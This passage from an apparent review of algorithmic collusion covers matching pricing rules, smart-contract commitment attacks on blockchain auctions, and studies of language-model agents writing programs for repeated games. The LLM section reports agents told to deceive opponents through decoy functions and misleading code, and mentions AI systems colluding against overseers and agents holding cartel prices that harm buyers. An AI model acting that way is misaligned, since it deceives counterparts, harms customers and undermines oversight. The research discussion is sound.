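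Exploiting a rival that uses "always monopoly" is profitable only if sellers revise their rules very rarely. A seller that charges 1.47 against it earns an extra 0.031 until the rival revises. The rival then switches to "match", and the exploiter earns 0.114 less than the monopoly profit until its own next revision. The loss outweighs the gain unless β is below 0.031/0.114, or about 0.27. At 5% interest, that means a seller revises its rule less than once in fifty years, and even then the sellers end up matching each other at 1.93.

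For some payoffs, Lamba and Zhuk find another equilibrium, in which both sellers run "reverse" and take turns charging the low price. They prove that prices always reach the monopoly level if a seller gains less by undercutting a high-priced rival than it loses by charging the high price against a low-priced one. The running example meets this condition (a gain of 0.031 against a loss of 0.105), so the alternating equilibrium can't arise there. Lamba and Zhuk also show that the condition holds for linear demand and for the logit demand used in the example.

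### More than two prices

With three possible prices there are 27 rules, and with four there are 256, so Lamba and Zhuk can no longer check every pair. Their general theorem, restated by Lamba and Zhuk (2026), in *Supplemental Appendix to Pricing with algorithms*, concerns two sellers whose possible prices are evenly spaced between the competitive and monopoly levels. It assumes that only settled prices affect profits, and that no seller may adopt a rule that sends prices round in an endless cycle. In every Markov perfect equilibrium:

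- from the first revision on, each seller's expected profit is at least the competitive profit;
- at least one seller's expected profit eventually stays at or above (1 − β) × (its profit when both charge one step below the monopoly price) + β × (the monopoly profit).

Suppose sellers in the running example could charge only 1.47, 1.70 or 1.93. Two sellers who both charge 1.70 earn 0.304 each, so the second bound lies between 0.304 and 0.337. With β at 0.99, it is almost exactly 0.337.

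The theorem guarantees near-monopoly profit for one seller but doesn't directly specify prices. Still, in the running example, a seller can earn 0.337 only when its rival charges at least 1.74, so buyers can't be getting competitive prices from both.

One seller may earn much less than the other. In an example with five prices, where 4 is the competitive price and 8 the monopoly price, Lamba and Zhuk construct an equilibrium in which prices can settle at 7 for one seller and 8 for the other. The cheaper seller earns 3.39 per customer and the more expensive one 2.41, compared with 2.95 each if both charged 8 and 1.90 each under competition. The cheaper seller follows a rule of undercutting every price above 4 by one step. Its rival accepts this because it expects the rule to stay in place and could not earn more at any other price.

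### One fast seller is enough

In that example one seller profits at the other's expense, although both have the same technology. Real retailers often have different technology. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2019) uses high-frequency price data to show that some online retailers can change prices more often than others and respond automatically to rivals. In the paper's model, simple rules based on rivals' prices can raise prices even in a competitive equilibrium.

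*Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) explains that a slow firm knows its faster rival can undercut whatever price it sets. The paper adds that the same holds when only one firm has committed to respond automatically.

In the running example, suppose seller 2 sets its price for the week and seller 1 then picks its best reply. Cutting its price would win seller 2 few customers, because seller 1 would cut its price too. Seller 2 does best by charging about 1.64, to which seller 1 replies with about 1.55. Seller 2 then earns 0.237 and seller 1 earns 0.295, both more than the 0.223 each would earn under competition, while consumer surplus falls from 0.715 to about 0.61.

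According to *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*, such firms are not colluding, because collusion requires each firm to give up short-run profit for long-run gain. Neither seller does that here. The outcome still meets the welfare test for collusion against a third party. Whether to call it collusion matters mainly for remedies, since banning agreements or retaliation would not change these prices, but slowing down the fast seller would.

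In *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, Brown and MacKay (2025) analyse a firm that can change its prices faster than its rival and can commit to a pricing rule. The firm chooses the most profitable rule that its rival will go along with. They find that the firm can raise prices substantially by itself, even if the rival cares only about short-run profit and cannot collude.

In the running example, a rule of this kind would be "charge 1.72 if the rival charges 1.93, and otherwise charge 1.47". The rival earns about 0.23 by charging 1.93 and at most 0.223 at any other price, so it charges 1.93, and the seller with the rule earns about 0.41. Only one of the two firms has a conditional code, and the other just chooses its most profitable price. Consumer surplus drops to about 0.42.

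### Shops that promise to match

Retailers used a version of the matching rule long before they used pricing software. A shop with a price-matching guarantee promises to match any lower price its customers find elsewhere. The economist Steven Salop argued in 1986 that such promises can help rivals keep prices high, even though they sound like fierce competition.

Suppose both sellers charge 1.93 and promise to match a rival's lower price. If one cuts its price to 1.66, the other's customers claim the same price, so the first seller gains no customers and earns about 0.29 instead of 0.337. The customers monitor prices and enforce the promise, and each saves money by doing so.

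Morten Hviid and Greg Shaffer pointed out in 1999 that claiming a refund under a guarantee takes effort, and that even small hassle costs can undo the guarantee's effect on prices. If the effort outweighs any refund below 0.03, a rival can undercut by 0.02 without triggering any claims. The first shop then has the same reason to undercut the rival, and the high price erodes. A pricing algorithm avoids this weakness because it lowers the price for every customer as soon as it detects a cut, however small, without anyone having to make a claim.

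### How far the result depends on its assumptions

Complexity is a stronger objection than secrecy, because a rival can probe a secret rule using only prices. Lamba and Zhuk's rules react only to the rival's latest price. If a rule also took account of the price before that, a hundred possible prices would give the rival 10,000 combinations to test. At one an hour, that would take more than a year, and the seller would probably have replaced the rule several times by then.

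Lamba and Zhuk concede that a rival may never fully decipher rules with many internal states, and that probing can be dangerous. If the rule is a grim trigger, a single experimental price cut sets off a permanent price war. Dorner complains more broadly that writers on algorithmic collusion often treat understanding another algorithm as trivial. It can be hard partly because each algorithm may have to model how the other models it. Pricing software that is hard to predict may therefore protect buyers better than software that is merely confidential.

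Some of the other simplifications matter less. Lamba and Zhuk show that their conclusions generally hold when they count the profits earned before prices settle, provided the rules react fast enough. In the two-price market, allowing cycles doesn't restore the competitive price. They leave markets with more than two sellers to future work.

The result depends much more on the restriction to Markov perfect equilibria. If sellers may also respond to the whole history of rules, the right concept is *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, in which each seller's plan must be optimal after every possible history. Lamba and Zhuk compute the possible outcomes for a market in which each seller earns 2 if both set high prices and 1 if both set low prices, while a lone undercutter earns 3 and its rival earns 0. With β at 0.4, only the monopoly outcome is possible. With β at 0.85, permanent competition is possible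 again, and so are outcomes in which one seller earns less than it would under competition.

In *Pricing Algorithms and Tacit Collusion*, Salcedo (2016) had earlier claimed that algorithms inevitably lead to collusion. He uses the broader equilibrium concept, and his pricing rules can also depend on past prices. He has to assume instead that customers arrive often and that firms seldom revise their algorithms. Under these assumptions, once both firms have had a chance to revise, their joint profits are very likely to stay close to a monopolist's.

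Salcedo illustrates the idea with the same payoffs and a market that lasts two days. Firm 1 copies whatever firm 2 charged the day before, and changes its algorithm overnight with probability μ. If firm 2 charges the low price on day one, it earns at most 2 + 2μ over both days. If it charges the high price on day one and the low price on day two, it earns at least 3 − 2μ, because firm 1 will probably still be copying the high price. When μ is below 1/4, the second plan is better, so firm 2 raises its price first, expecting firm 1 to keep its algorithm.

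That trust is what critics doubt. Calvano and colleagues object that Salcedo's claim hinges on each algorithm being able to decode others that meanwhile stay unchanged, and they call its practical relevance controversial. Lamba and Zhuk make a similar complaint about timing: at 5% interest, even a β of 0.5 means one revision in twenty years. Their own 2026 theorem for subgame-perfect equilibrium has the same limitation. It guarantees the monopoly price if

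β / (1 − β) < min(1/4, x, y) / (1 + x + y)

where x is the gain from undercutting and y the loss from being undercut, each divided by the gain from moving from the competitive to the monopoly price. In the running market x is about 0.27 and y about 0.92, so the condition holds only if each seller revises less than once in about 175 years. It is a sufficient condition, and the true threshold may be less extreme, but no online retailer comes anywhere near it.

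For realistic revision rates, the prediction depends on the Markov assumption. Lamba and Zhuk defend this assumption by showing what sustaining competition would require without it. In their example with β at 0.85, if one seller switches from "always competitive" to "match", the sellers might have to follow with thirteen rounds of "always competitive" and then an irregular mixture of "always monopoly" and "always competitive" to make the switch unprofitable. Two firms seem unlikely to expect this of each other. But this shows only that competition is awkward to sustain by deliberate strategy. Firms that never probe their rivals, or never think of matching, could stay at 1.47 without any such plan.

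### If the rules were published

If an AI agent published its pricing rule, a rival would not need to probe the agent to learn it. Even a rule with a long memory would not be an obstacle, as long as the rival could understand the text. A rival could work out the agent's responses more easily from a source-code formula than from a written instruction to a language model, since the instruction alone may not determine how the model responds to each price. The agent could also react quickly. If it chose each new rule by calculating the best reply to the rival's current rule, it would satisfy the Markov assumption by design, which a human manager with a long memory might not.

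Publishing a pricing rule doesn't commit a seller to keeping it. If the seller can replace the rule within seconds, a rival has no reason to count on it, and the sellers are back in something like an ordinary repeated market. The rule must stay in force for much longer than it takes to react to a price. A firm's own approval process might ensure this, and so might a well-meant regulation. If a regulator required sellers to publish their pricing rules and give a month's notice of any change, the sellers would have both the transparency and the commitment that matching requires.

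## Bidders whose smart contracts respond to one another

A *smart contract* is a program on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, that can hold money and place bids for its owner. Anyone can read it, and not even its owner can change it once it is running, so it is a public commitment that other contracts can respond to. It provides this transparency and commitment without help from a regulator.

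Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) study what bidders could do with such contracts in an auction of several identical items in *Stackelberg Attacks on Auctions and Blockchain Transaction Fee Mechanisms*. One bidder commits first and secures an item for almost nothing. The others accept this because a nearly free lottery for the remaining items is worth more to them than a bidding war. The auctioneer is the injured third party and loses most of the revenue.

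Their auction models how blockchains charge for space. Users compete to get their transactions into the next block, a batch of limited size, by offering a tip to the block producer, who assembles the block and acts as the auctioneer. On Ethereum, a large blockchain, users also pay a base fee, which the system destroys, so "free" there means free of the tip.

### Three bidders and two items

Suppose two items are for sale and three bidders each want one. An item is worth 4 to the low bidder, 6 to the middle bidder and 10 to the high bidder, and all three know these values. Winners pay what they bid. In an ordinary auction, the middle and high bidders only have to outbid the low bidder, so each pays just over 4. They earn about 2 and 6, the low bidder earns nothing, and the auctioneer receives about 8.

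Now suppose the high bidder first publishes a contract. It will bid two cents if both of the others commit to bidding one cent, and otherwise it will make its usual bid of just over 4. If the others comply, the high bidder wins an item for certain and they tie for the second, which goes to one of them at random. Ignoring the cents, the incentives are:

- The low bidder has an even chance of an item worth 4, so it expects to earn 2. If it refuses, it earns nothing.
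- The middle bidder has an even chance of an item worth 6, so it expects 3. If it refuses, it is back in the ordinary auction and earns 2.
- The high bidder earns 10 instead of 6.

All three gain, and the auctioneer receives three cents.

The middle bidder is most likely to refuse. If an item were worth 9 to it, it would earn 5 in the ordinary auction and expect only 4.5 from the lottery. It complies only if its value is less than twice the low bidder's.

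For the threat to work, refusing must also bring back real competition. In the contract that Landis and Schwartzbach use for their proof, bidders with low values fall back to bidding zero, so the middle bidder could refuse and win the second item for a cent. The threat works if the low bidder instead goes back to bidding up to its full value of 4.

### The advantage of committing first

The results depend on who commits first:

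| First to commit | Low bidder earns | Middle bidder earns | High bidder earns | Auctioneer receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| High bidder | 2 | 3 | 10 | almost 0 |
| Low bidder | 4 | 3 | 5 | almost 0 |
| Middle bidder (the threat fails) | 0 | 2 | 6 | 8 |

The low bidder needs a harsher threat than the high bidder. It commits to bidding just over 6 if the others refuse, although an item is worth only 4 to it. The middle bidder would then win nothing, and the high bidder would pay about 6 and earn 4. Both prefer the lottery, but the high bidder ends up with 5, less than the 6 it would earn if nobody had a contract.

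The middle bidder can't threaten the high bidder in this way. With two items for sale, however much the middle bidder offers, the high bidder still has to outbid only the low bidder. The high bidder therefore keeps its 6 and turns down a lottery worth 5.

The result builds on a model from *Game theory on the blockchain* (Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach, 2021), in which players deploy contracts one after another and an earlier contract can specify a response to every later one. Later players must take the first contract as given. If the middle bidder responded to the high bidder's contract by demanding the certain item for itself, it would set off the bidding war and earn 2 instead of 3. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach point out that being able to commit first is never a disadvantage, since a player can always deploy an empty contract that commits it to nothing.

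The high bidder loses nothing if its threat fails, because it then makes the bid it would have made anyway. In a blog post, *Smart Contract Commitment Attacks*, Landis and Schwartzbach say this makes the scheme particularly robust, since the leader risks little if some bidders never see the contract. The low bidder would lose 2 if it carried out its threat, so the others have reason to believe the threat only because the low bidder can't withdraw the contract.

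### Why the bidders need no agreement

The leader's contract sets the terms, and the other bidders can read them and comply without talking to the leader. Landis and Schwartzbach write in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) that the bidders "spontaneously collude". The contract can check whether each of the others has deployed exactly the text it requires, much as the copy-matching code does. The leader publishes that text, whereas two sellers with copy-matching code first have to obtain the same file.

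Committing first also replaces bargaining. A cartel normally has to decide how to share the gains, and its members may want different deals. Gafni and Yaish (2024), in *Barriers to Collusion-resistant Transaction Fee Mechanisms*, note that McAfee and McMillan's earlier work on bidding cartels emphasised this problem. In the example, the high bidder and the low bidder would each prefer their own contract, and whichever bidder commits first determines which contract they use.

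The cartel between the two sellers was more equal. They submitted their programs simultaneously, neither could dictate terms, and each earned 0.337. When the high bidder leads the bidders' cartel, it gains 4, the low bidder gains 2 and the middle bidder gains 1. When the low bidder leads, the cartel harms the high bidder even though the high bidder is a member.

Smart contracts can also let all players commit at the same time, so that no one is the leader. In *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*, Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2025) study players who commit this way to rules that respond to the others' actions. In a prisoner's dilemma, both players can commit to the same "match" rule that the pricing algorithms used, and neither then risks doing worse than under mutual defection. In a game where players fund a public good, each can match the average contribution of the others, rounded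 down, so that everyone contributes in full. Gudmundsson and Hougaard call their main message positive, which is true for the players, but the model includes no one else's payoffs.

The auctioneer loses more from the auction cartel than the bidders gain. An ordinary auction gives the items to the two bidders who value them most, for a total value of 16. When the high bidder leads, the lottery sometimes gives an item to the low bidder instead of the middle bidder. The expected total falls to 15, with the bidders together gaining 7 and the auctioneer losing 8. When the low bidder leads, the total is 12, with the bidders together gaining 4 and the auctioneer again losing 8. Both outcomes meet the welfare test for collusion against a third party.

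Landis and Schwartzbach measure welfare differently. Their "price of defiance" is the bidders' total earnings with the contract divided by their total without it, which is 15/8, or about 1.9, when the high bidder leads. They suggest that blockchains might do better to allocate space by lottery when bidders have similar values. But their measure leaves out the auctioneer, and they acknowledge that widespread use of the scheme could make the auctions unviable.

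### How similar the bidders must be

With more bidders, somebody is more likely to have a value too high for the lottery to be attractive. The leader can win over such bidders by promising them free items too. Suppose there are n bidders and m items, and the leader sets aside k items for itself and the bidders it favours. The other n − k bidders enter a lottery for m − k items. If p is the price in the ordinary auction, a bidder with value v prefers the lottery when

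v × (m − k) / (n − k) > v − p

which is the same as

v / p < (n − k) / (n − m).

The bidder with the highest value in the lottery is the hardest to persuade, so if the condition holds for that bidder, it holds for all of them. The scheme must leave at least one item for the lottery, so it needs at least two items and three bidders.

Suppose there are 150 bidders and 100 items. If the leader sets aside only its own item, no bidder in the lottery may value an item at more than about three times the auction price. If the leader sets aside 69 items, the limit falls to 1.62 times the price, but it no longer applies to the bidders with the highest values.

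Landis and Schwartzbach also ask how often bidders' values would satisfy the condition. They define congestion, α, as the number of excess bidders divided by the number of items, so 150 bidders for 100 items gives an α of 0.5. For values drawn from a uniform distribution, they claim the scheme works with overwhelming probability in large auctions if α is below 0.53. For a Pareto distribution, in which most values are close to a minimum and a few are very high, the limit depends on the distribution's shape and is at most about 0.69.

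The claim about uniform values seems too strong. Suppose the 150 bidders have values of 1, 2, 3, …, 150, so that the auction price is about 50. The leader is one of the 69 highest bidders and sets aside items for all of them. The remaining 81 bidders enter a lottery for 31 items. The highest of these, with a value of 81, expects 81 × 31/81 = 31 from the lottery and would earn 81 − 50 = 31 in the auction. The two are equal however many items the leader sets aside. If the values are random, small chance differences decide whether that bidder complies, which is hard to reconcile with a claim of overwhelming probability. The proof uses n as an exponent where the formula it cites has n − k + 1, which probably explains the discrepancy. A leader who knows the values could still choose k to suit them, so the scheme may often be possible, but with little margin. The Pareto case is safer because most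 bidders have similar values.

The leader needs to know the values at least roughly. Landis and Schwartzbach consider this realistic for large blockchains, where pending transactions are public and services estimate the going tip.

Attitudes to risk are a more serious problem. In the small example, the middle bidder gives up a certain 2 for a 50% chance of 6. If its satisfaction grew with the square root of its earnings, it would refuse, because the certain 2 would be worth 1.41 to it and the gamble only 1.22. A firm that buys block space every day would have less reason to worry, since its results would average out.

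### What the auctioneer can do about it

So far the auctioneer has accepted every bid. A real block producer chooses which transactions to include, and *A Small Collusion is All You Need* (Gafni, 2025) allows for block producers that drop bids or add fake ones. The auctioneer could also refuse very low bids. In the three-bidder example, a minimum bid of 2 would reduce the middle bidder's expected gain from the high bidder's lottery to half of 6 − 2, or 2, which is what it would earn by refusing the lottery. With a minimum just above 2, the middle bidder would refuse, and the auctioneer would get its usual 8. The same minimum would also make the low bidder's threat fail, because the high bidder would rather pay about 6 than enter the lottery. The leader might respond by paying the reluctant bidder to join, which the example doesn't allow for.

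The auctioneer can use smart contracts too. *Truthful, Credible, and Optimal Auctions for Matroids via Blockchains and Commitments* (2025) describes an auctioneer that runs a revenue-maximising auction through one. *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2024) lets block producers make the threats, with the user as the victim. Suppose a transaction is worth 1 to a user and loses 10% of its value if it has to wait for the next block. Without contracts, the first block producer can charge only 0.1, because the user could wait for the second producer, who would charge nothing. With a contract, the first producer threatens to charge nothing unless every later producer commits to a price of 1. The later producers would earn nothing by refusing, so they have no reason to refuse. The user then can't get a lower price by waiting, and the first producer takes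 the full value of 1.

An auction can therefore resist one kind of collusion and be vulnerable to another. Gafni finds that auctions in which winners pay their own bids, including Ethereum's version, resist coalitions that include both bidders and the auctioneer. This is consistent with the earlier result, because such a coalition gains nothing when its bidders take money from the auctioneer.

In *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, Landis and Schwartzbach prove that determining whether a system is immune to such commitments is computationally intractable in general, though not for two players who can see each other's moves. They also compare two escrow systems, which hold a buyer's payment until a sale is complete, and show that only one is immune. In the other, the seller can commit to a strategy that forces the buyer to dispute the delivery of goods that did arrive, and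 so lose a deposit.

### No known case

Nobody appears to have reported bidders colluding through contracts of this kind on a live blockchain, or to have published a rebuttal of the theory. Landis and Schwartzbach say in their blog post that the scheme isn't feasible today, partly because current blockchains don't let tips depend on other people's contracts in the way it requires. But they fear that the underlying problem can't be fixed if blockchains become more capable. Gafni notes that colluders also have little time to coordinate, because Ethereum produces a block about every 12 seconds. A contract published in advance would save them some messages, but the other bidders would still have to respond before the block closed.

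Bidders on blockchains have colluded by simpler means. Gafni cites evidence that bidders in auctions on the Polkadot blockchain took turns to avoid competing with one another. In sales of digital collectibles, some bidders scared off competitors with a high bid and withdrew it at the last minute so that a low bid could win. The bids that won this way totaled about $940,000.

The closest parallel to the leader's contract comes from a German spectrum auction in the 1990s. *What Really Matters in Auction Design* (Klemperer, 2002) describes how the phone company Mannesmann opened by bidding 18.18 million marks per megahertz on half of the ten blocks for sale. Its rival T-Mobil noticed that a 10% raise would bring this to about 20 million and took the bid as an offer to split the market. T-Mobil bid 20 million for those five blocks and left the other five to Mannesmann. The auction closed after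 two rounds, with both firms paying the same low price. One of T-Mobil's managers said afterwards that there had been no agreement. Mannesmann's public bid was enough to propose the deal, although, unlike a smart contract, it didn't bind Mannesmann to stay out of T-Mobil's half.

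## Language models that write programs to read an opponent's code

Researchers designed the programs, pricing rules and contracts discussed so far by hand. A firm could instead have a language model write its pricing program and study its rival's. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested both skills. The models could usually tell from a program's text whether it would cooperate, and they wrote programs that responded to an opponent's strategy. But after the first round, these programs used the opponent's code much less while running. The games also had no third parties who could be harmed.

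### Predicting cooperation from a program's text

The reading test uses 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, taken from a public library of Python programs. They average 76 lines, and 85 involve randomness. A model reads the code of one strategy and predicts whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner found the right answers by running the strategies.

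A strategy's name or comments could reveal the answer, so the test has three versions. The first shows the original code. The second removes the comments and masks the strategy names. The third scrambles nearly every name in the program, including variable and function names, but doesn't change its logic.

| Model | Original | Masked | Scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
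| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering at once | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

The best models scored only a few points lower without the names, so they must have followed the logic. Models did worse on strategies that involve randomness.

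An accuracy of 88% would be enough to support a cartel in the running market. Suppose seller 2's program charges 1.93 if it judges that seller 1's program will do so, and otherwise charges 1.47. If the judgment is right 88% of the time, seller 1 earns 0.311 on average by charging 1.93 and 0.240 by undercutting. Cooperation pays as long as

accuracy ≥ (0.368 − 0.118) / (0.337 − 0.118 + 0.368 − 0.223) ≈ 0.69.

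However, the test is easier than the task a seller would face. It covers only how a strategy treats an opponent that always cooperates, so the correct answer can be "yes" both for a strategy that punishes defection and for one that never does. A seller would want to tell them apart, because it can safely undercut only the one that never punishes. The strategies in the library also respond to an opponent's past moves, whereas a conditional code responds to the opponent's code. The scores need a baseline too, because a model that always gave the more common answer would be right more than half the time. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's summary of the dataset doesn't give the number of strategies for each answer.

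### Ten rounds of rewriting

In the second experiment, two agents based on the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each run had ten "meta-rounds":

1. Each agent receives the history of play and the program its opponent used in the previous meta-round.
2. It describes a strategy in words and then turns the description into a Python program.
3. The two programs play a game. Each can read the other's current text while it runs.
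4. The agents see the scores and write new programs.

The two games were a ten-round prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player move around a small grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gains one point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses two points. Players cooperate by taking only coins of their own colour. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner chose the Coin Game partly because models can't rely on a famous strategy for it, such as tit for tat, which probably appears often in their training data.

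Each agent received one of three instructions. *Plain* agents were told to maximise their score. *Honest* agents were told to do so as cooperatively as they could, without deceiving or harming the opponent, though they could defend themselves. *Deceptive* agents were told they could mislead the opponent, including through the logic or presentation of their code. Each pairing played ten runs.

All three types generally scored best against honest agents. Plain and deceptive agents exploited the honest ones only moderately, and the deceptive agents didn't substantially outscore their opponents.

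To find out how the agents adapted, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had another model, GPT-4o, compare each new program with the opponent's previous one. From the second meta-round on, GPT-4o classed only 9.9% of the responses as developed independently of the opponent. Honest agents mostly wrote defences against the opponent's strategy and sometimes copied parts of it. Deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they used feints with any frequency.

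One deceptive agent in the Coin Game planned a program that would predict its opponent's next move and choose the best reply. It also planned to hide this behind a decoy function and misleading comments. The finished program does look one move ahead, but it contains neither the decoy nor the comments, probably in part because the instructions for writing code prohibited comments. GPT-4o saw the agents' written plans as well as their code, so it could identify a feint from the stated intention. The opponent saw only the code, so a feint included in this count may not have fooled anyone.

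### Why the programs stopped reading

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also traced how each running program used the text of its opponent's code, following it through assignments, function calls and conditions. In both games, this use was highest in the first meta-round and then fell sharply, even though the agents kept adapting to each other.

In the first meta-round, an agent has no earlier program to study, so only its program can inspect the opponent's code, and only during play. In later meta-rounds, the agent can read the opponent's last program before writing its own and build its response into the new program. The language model also reads code better than the programs it writes, which have only simple tools, such as searching for words or parsing the code's structure. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents soon found that variants of tit for tat, which need only the opponent's past moves,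 did nearly as well as anything else, and the programs became simpler over time. In the Coin Game, the programs became more complex for most of the run.

The experiment shows that the models can recognise a conditionally cooperative strategy and write a suitable response. But a response to the previous round's program doesn't protect an agent if the opponent has since replaced that program. After the first meta-round, the agents mostly behaved like the firms that revise their pricing rules after probing a rival's, with ordinary reciprocity between revisions. Two sellers who meet only once can't rely on revision or reciprocity, so they would need programs that read each other during play.

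A smaller experiment came closer to this. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked two instances of DeepSeek-V3, which didn't coordinate, to write programs that cooperate with similar programs, not just exact copies. Over ten runs of a 20-round prisoner's dilemma, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After a round in which both had cooperated, both cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases.

This looks like a way for sellers to collude without exchanging a file. But the prompt suggested tit for tat as a fallback and recommended cooperating at first, which could produce similar figures even if the programs were bad at judging similarity. The programs also played only against each other, so the result doesn't show whether they would have refused to cooperate with a seller that undercut them. The instances had no contact, but they shared a model and a prompt, as two firms might if they bought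 their pricing software from the same supplier.

### Which instructions last

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average scores to simulate a population in which the more successful types of agent become more common. In the Coin Game, plain agents replaced all the honest and deceptive ones. In the prisoner's dilemma, the population could end up all honest or all deceptive, depending on the starting mix. Honest agents probably survived there because tit for tat is cooperative, effective and easy to program.

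Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe the stable populations as approximate program equilibria. This is generous, because the simulation compares only three instructions given to one model, rather than every program an agent could submit. The populations are also labelled by what the agents were told to do rather than what they did, so the agents in an all-deceptive population do not necessarily all defect.

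### An honest agent could still join a cartel

Neither game can show whether these agents would collude against a third party. In the prisoner's dilemma, only the two players receive payoffs, and in the Coin Game, a player can hurt only its opponent. More cooperation is therefore always better for everyone in the game.

The honest instruction is to cooperate whenever possible, which in the running market example means charging 1.93, and not to harm the opponent's performance. It doesn't mention customers. An agent that followed it exactly would keep to the cartel price, while the plain and deceptive agents would at least sometimes try to undercut. These games don't test whether a model would hold back from colluding if its prompt mentioned buyers.

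Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner propose adding more players to study collusion, for example when two agents pair up to outcompete a third. That would be useful, but the third agent would presumably submit a program too and could defend itself, unlike a household buying from two sellers. Duclaux and colleagues treat cooperation between programs as a model of collusion, with two AI systems undermining the people who oversee them. But their payoff table includes only the two programs, so the harm to the overseers is part of the interpretation and doesn't affect the results.

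### Recognising a name instead of reading code

An agent could skip reading its rival's code if it only had to know which model the rival uses. The rule "charge 1.93 if the rival is a copy of me" works like the copy-matching code, but checks the model's name instead of the program's text. If the rival will make the same choice as seller 1 with probability s, seller 1 expects to earn more by charging 1.93 when s is above 0.69, the same threshold as for reading accuracy. A language model might follow this reasoning, though many decision theorists would reject it because seller 1's choice doesn't cause the rival's.

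Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested whether models play differently depending on whom they are told they are playing. Two models played 20 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, each player received 10 points and chose how many to put into a common pot, which was multiplied by 1.6 and split equally. A player got back only 0.8 of each point it contributed, so it did best by contributing nothing. But if both contributed everything, each would earn 16 points instead of 10. Some models were told that they were playing "another AI agent" and others that they were playing themselves. The second claim was false, since GPT-4o was paired with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3.

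The case most relevant to pricing is when both models were told to maximise their own payoff. In that case, all four models contributed 2.0 to 3.3 points more on average when they believed they faced themselves. When both were told to prioritise collective welfare, all four contributed 0.4 to 2.8 points less on average if they believed this.

The effect depended heavily on the set-up. Long and Teplica repeated the experiment with reworded prompts that didn't ask for reasoning or repeat the opponent's name every round. When both models were pursuing their own payoff, the changes in contributions ranged from 0.6 points less to 0.5 points more. In a third experiment, each model played with three real copies of itself. Qwen3 with the selfish prompt contributed up to 2.5 points more when told this, Llama 4 contributed less, and Sonnet 4 showed no significant difference. A shared name can therefore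 encourage selfish agents to cooperate, but a firm couldn't rely on it to sustain a cartel.

Models also differed drastically in a more recent study, *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026), which gave them a graded signal of how similar the other agent was. Some modern models responded consistently across different cooperation problems. The data behind the similarity score made little or no difference to cooperation. When models judged similarity themselves from another model's reasoning, they systematically rated it as highly similar to their own. This tendency could help a cartel, since agents built on different models might cooperate as if they were copies, but it would also expose them to a rival that undercuts them.

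Group identity can also reduce cooperation. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), groups of 9 to 25 agents from up to five model families had to reach joint decisions. When the agents could see one another's model family, they clustered by label, and their success rate in strictly cooperative tasks fell from 96% to 81%. A cartel usually needs most of the large sellers in a market, so visible labels might hinder one whose members use different models. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) measured how often models went along with a majority instead of giving the correct answer. The rate rose from 13.3% to 16.4% when the majority came from the model's own family, but the difference was not statistically significant.

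### How much one agent must respond to another

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner assume that programs can see each other's full source code, which they acknowledge may be unrealistic. Duclaux and colleagues' experiments with partial information suggest that programs can cooperate with much less. Each program receives probabilities for which program it is facing, and cooperates if the probability that its opponent is a suitable partner reaches a set minimum. With a minimum of 50%, full cooperation became possible once signals about behaviour removed 14% of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity. With a minimum of 80%, the signals had to remove 48%, and a minimum of 100% required complete transparency. These sharp thresholds depend on an assumption about an unsolved problem in proof theory. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but without a single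 threshold.

Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, replace programs with adjustable numbers, which is closer to how neural networks work. In their model, each seller would have a setting θ, and seller 1 would charge 1.93 with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ₁ + γθ₂)))

where the coupling γ measures how strongly a seller responds to its rival's setting compared with its own. Each seller repeatedly adjusts its own setting in whatever direction increases its profit.

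Suppose both settings are at zero, so each seller charges 1.93 half the time. If seller 1 raises its setting slightly, its own probability of charging 1.93 goes up, and seller 2's goes up by γ times as much. Per unit of probability, the first change costs seller 1 an average of 0.068 and the second is worth 0.182. Seller 1 therefore moves towards the high price if γ is above 0.068/0.182, or about 0.37. Todorov and colleagues give the general threshold as

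γ* = (T + P − R − S) / (R + T − P − S)

where R is the payoff from mutual cooperation, P from mutual defection, T from defecting against a cooperator and S from cooperating with a defector. For the standard payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0, it is 3/7.

The threshold of 0.37 is equivalent to 69% reading accuracy, because a reader with that accuracy charges 1.93 against 69% of cooperators and 31% of undercutters, a difference of about 0.37.

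Passing the threshold determines only which way learning moves from the midpoint. With the standard payoffs and a coupling of 0.7, full cooperation gives a player 3 points, and the player could still gain about 1 more by abandoning it. With a coupling of 1.5, full cooperation was an equilibrium. The coupling needed also depends on the starting point. By Todorov and colleagues' formula, sellers in the running market that almost always charge 1.47 would need a coupling of about 0.72 before they began to raise prices.

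In these calculations the coupling is fixed in advance, but Todorov and colleagues also let the players learn it, along with the other parameters of a small neural network. Players that started with a coupling of 1.5 reached high joint payoffs, but those that started with none did not reliably find it. In this model at least, selfish learners can sustain conditional cooperation that is built in, but they often fail to discover it on their own.

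## Learning algorithms that set prices, in simulation and at German petrol stations
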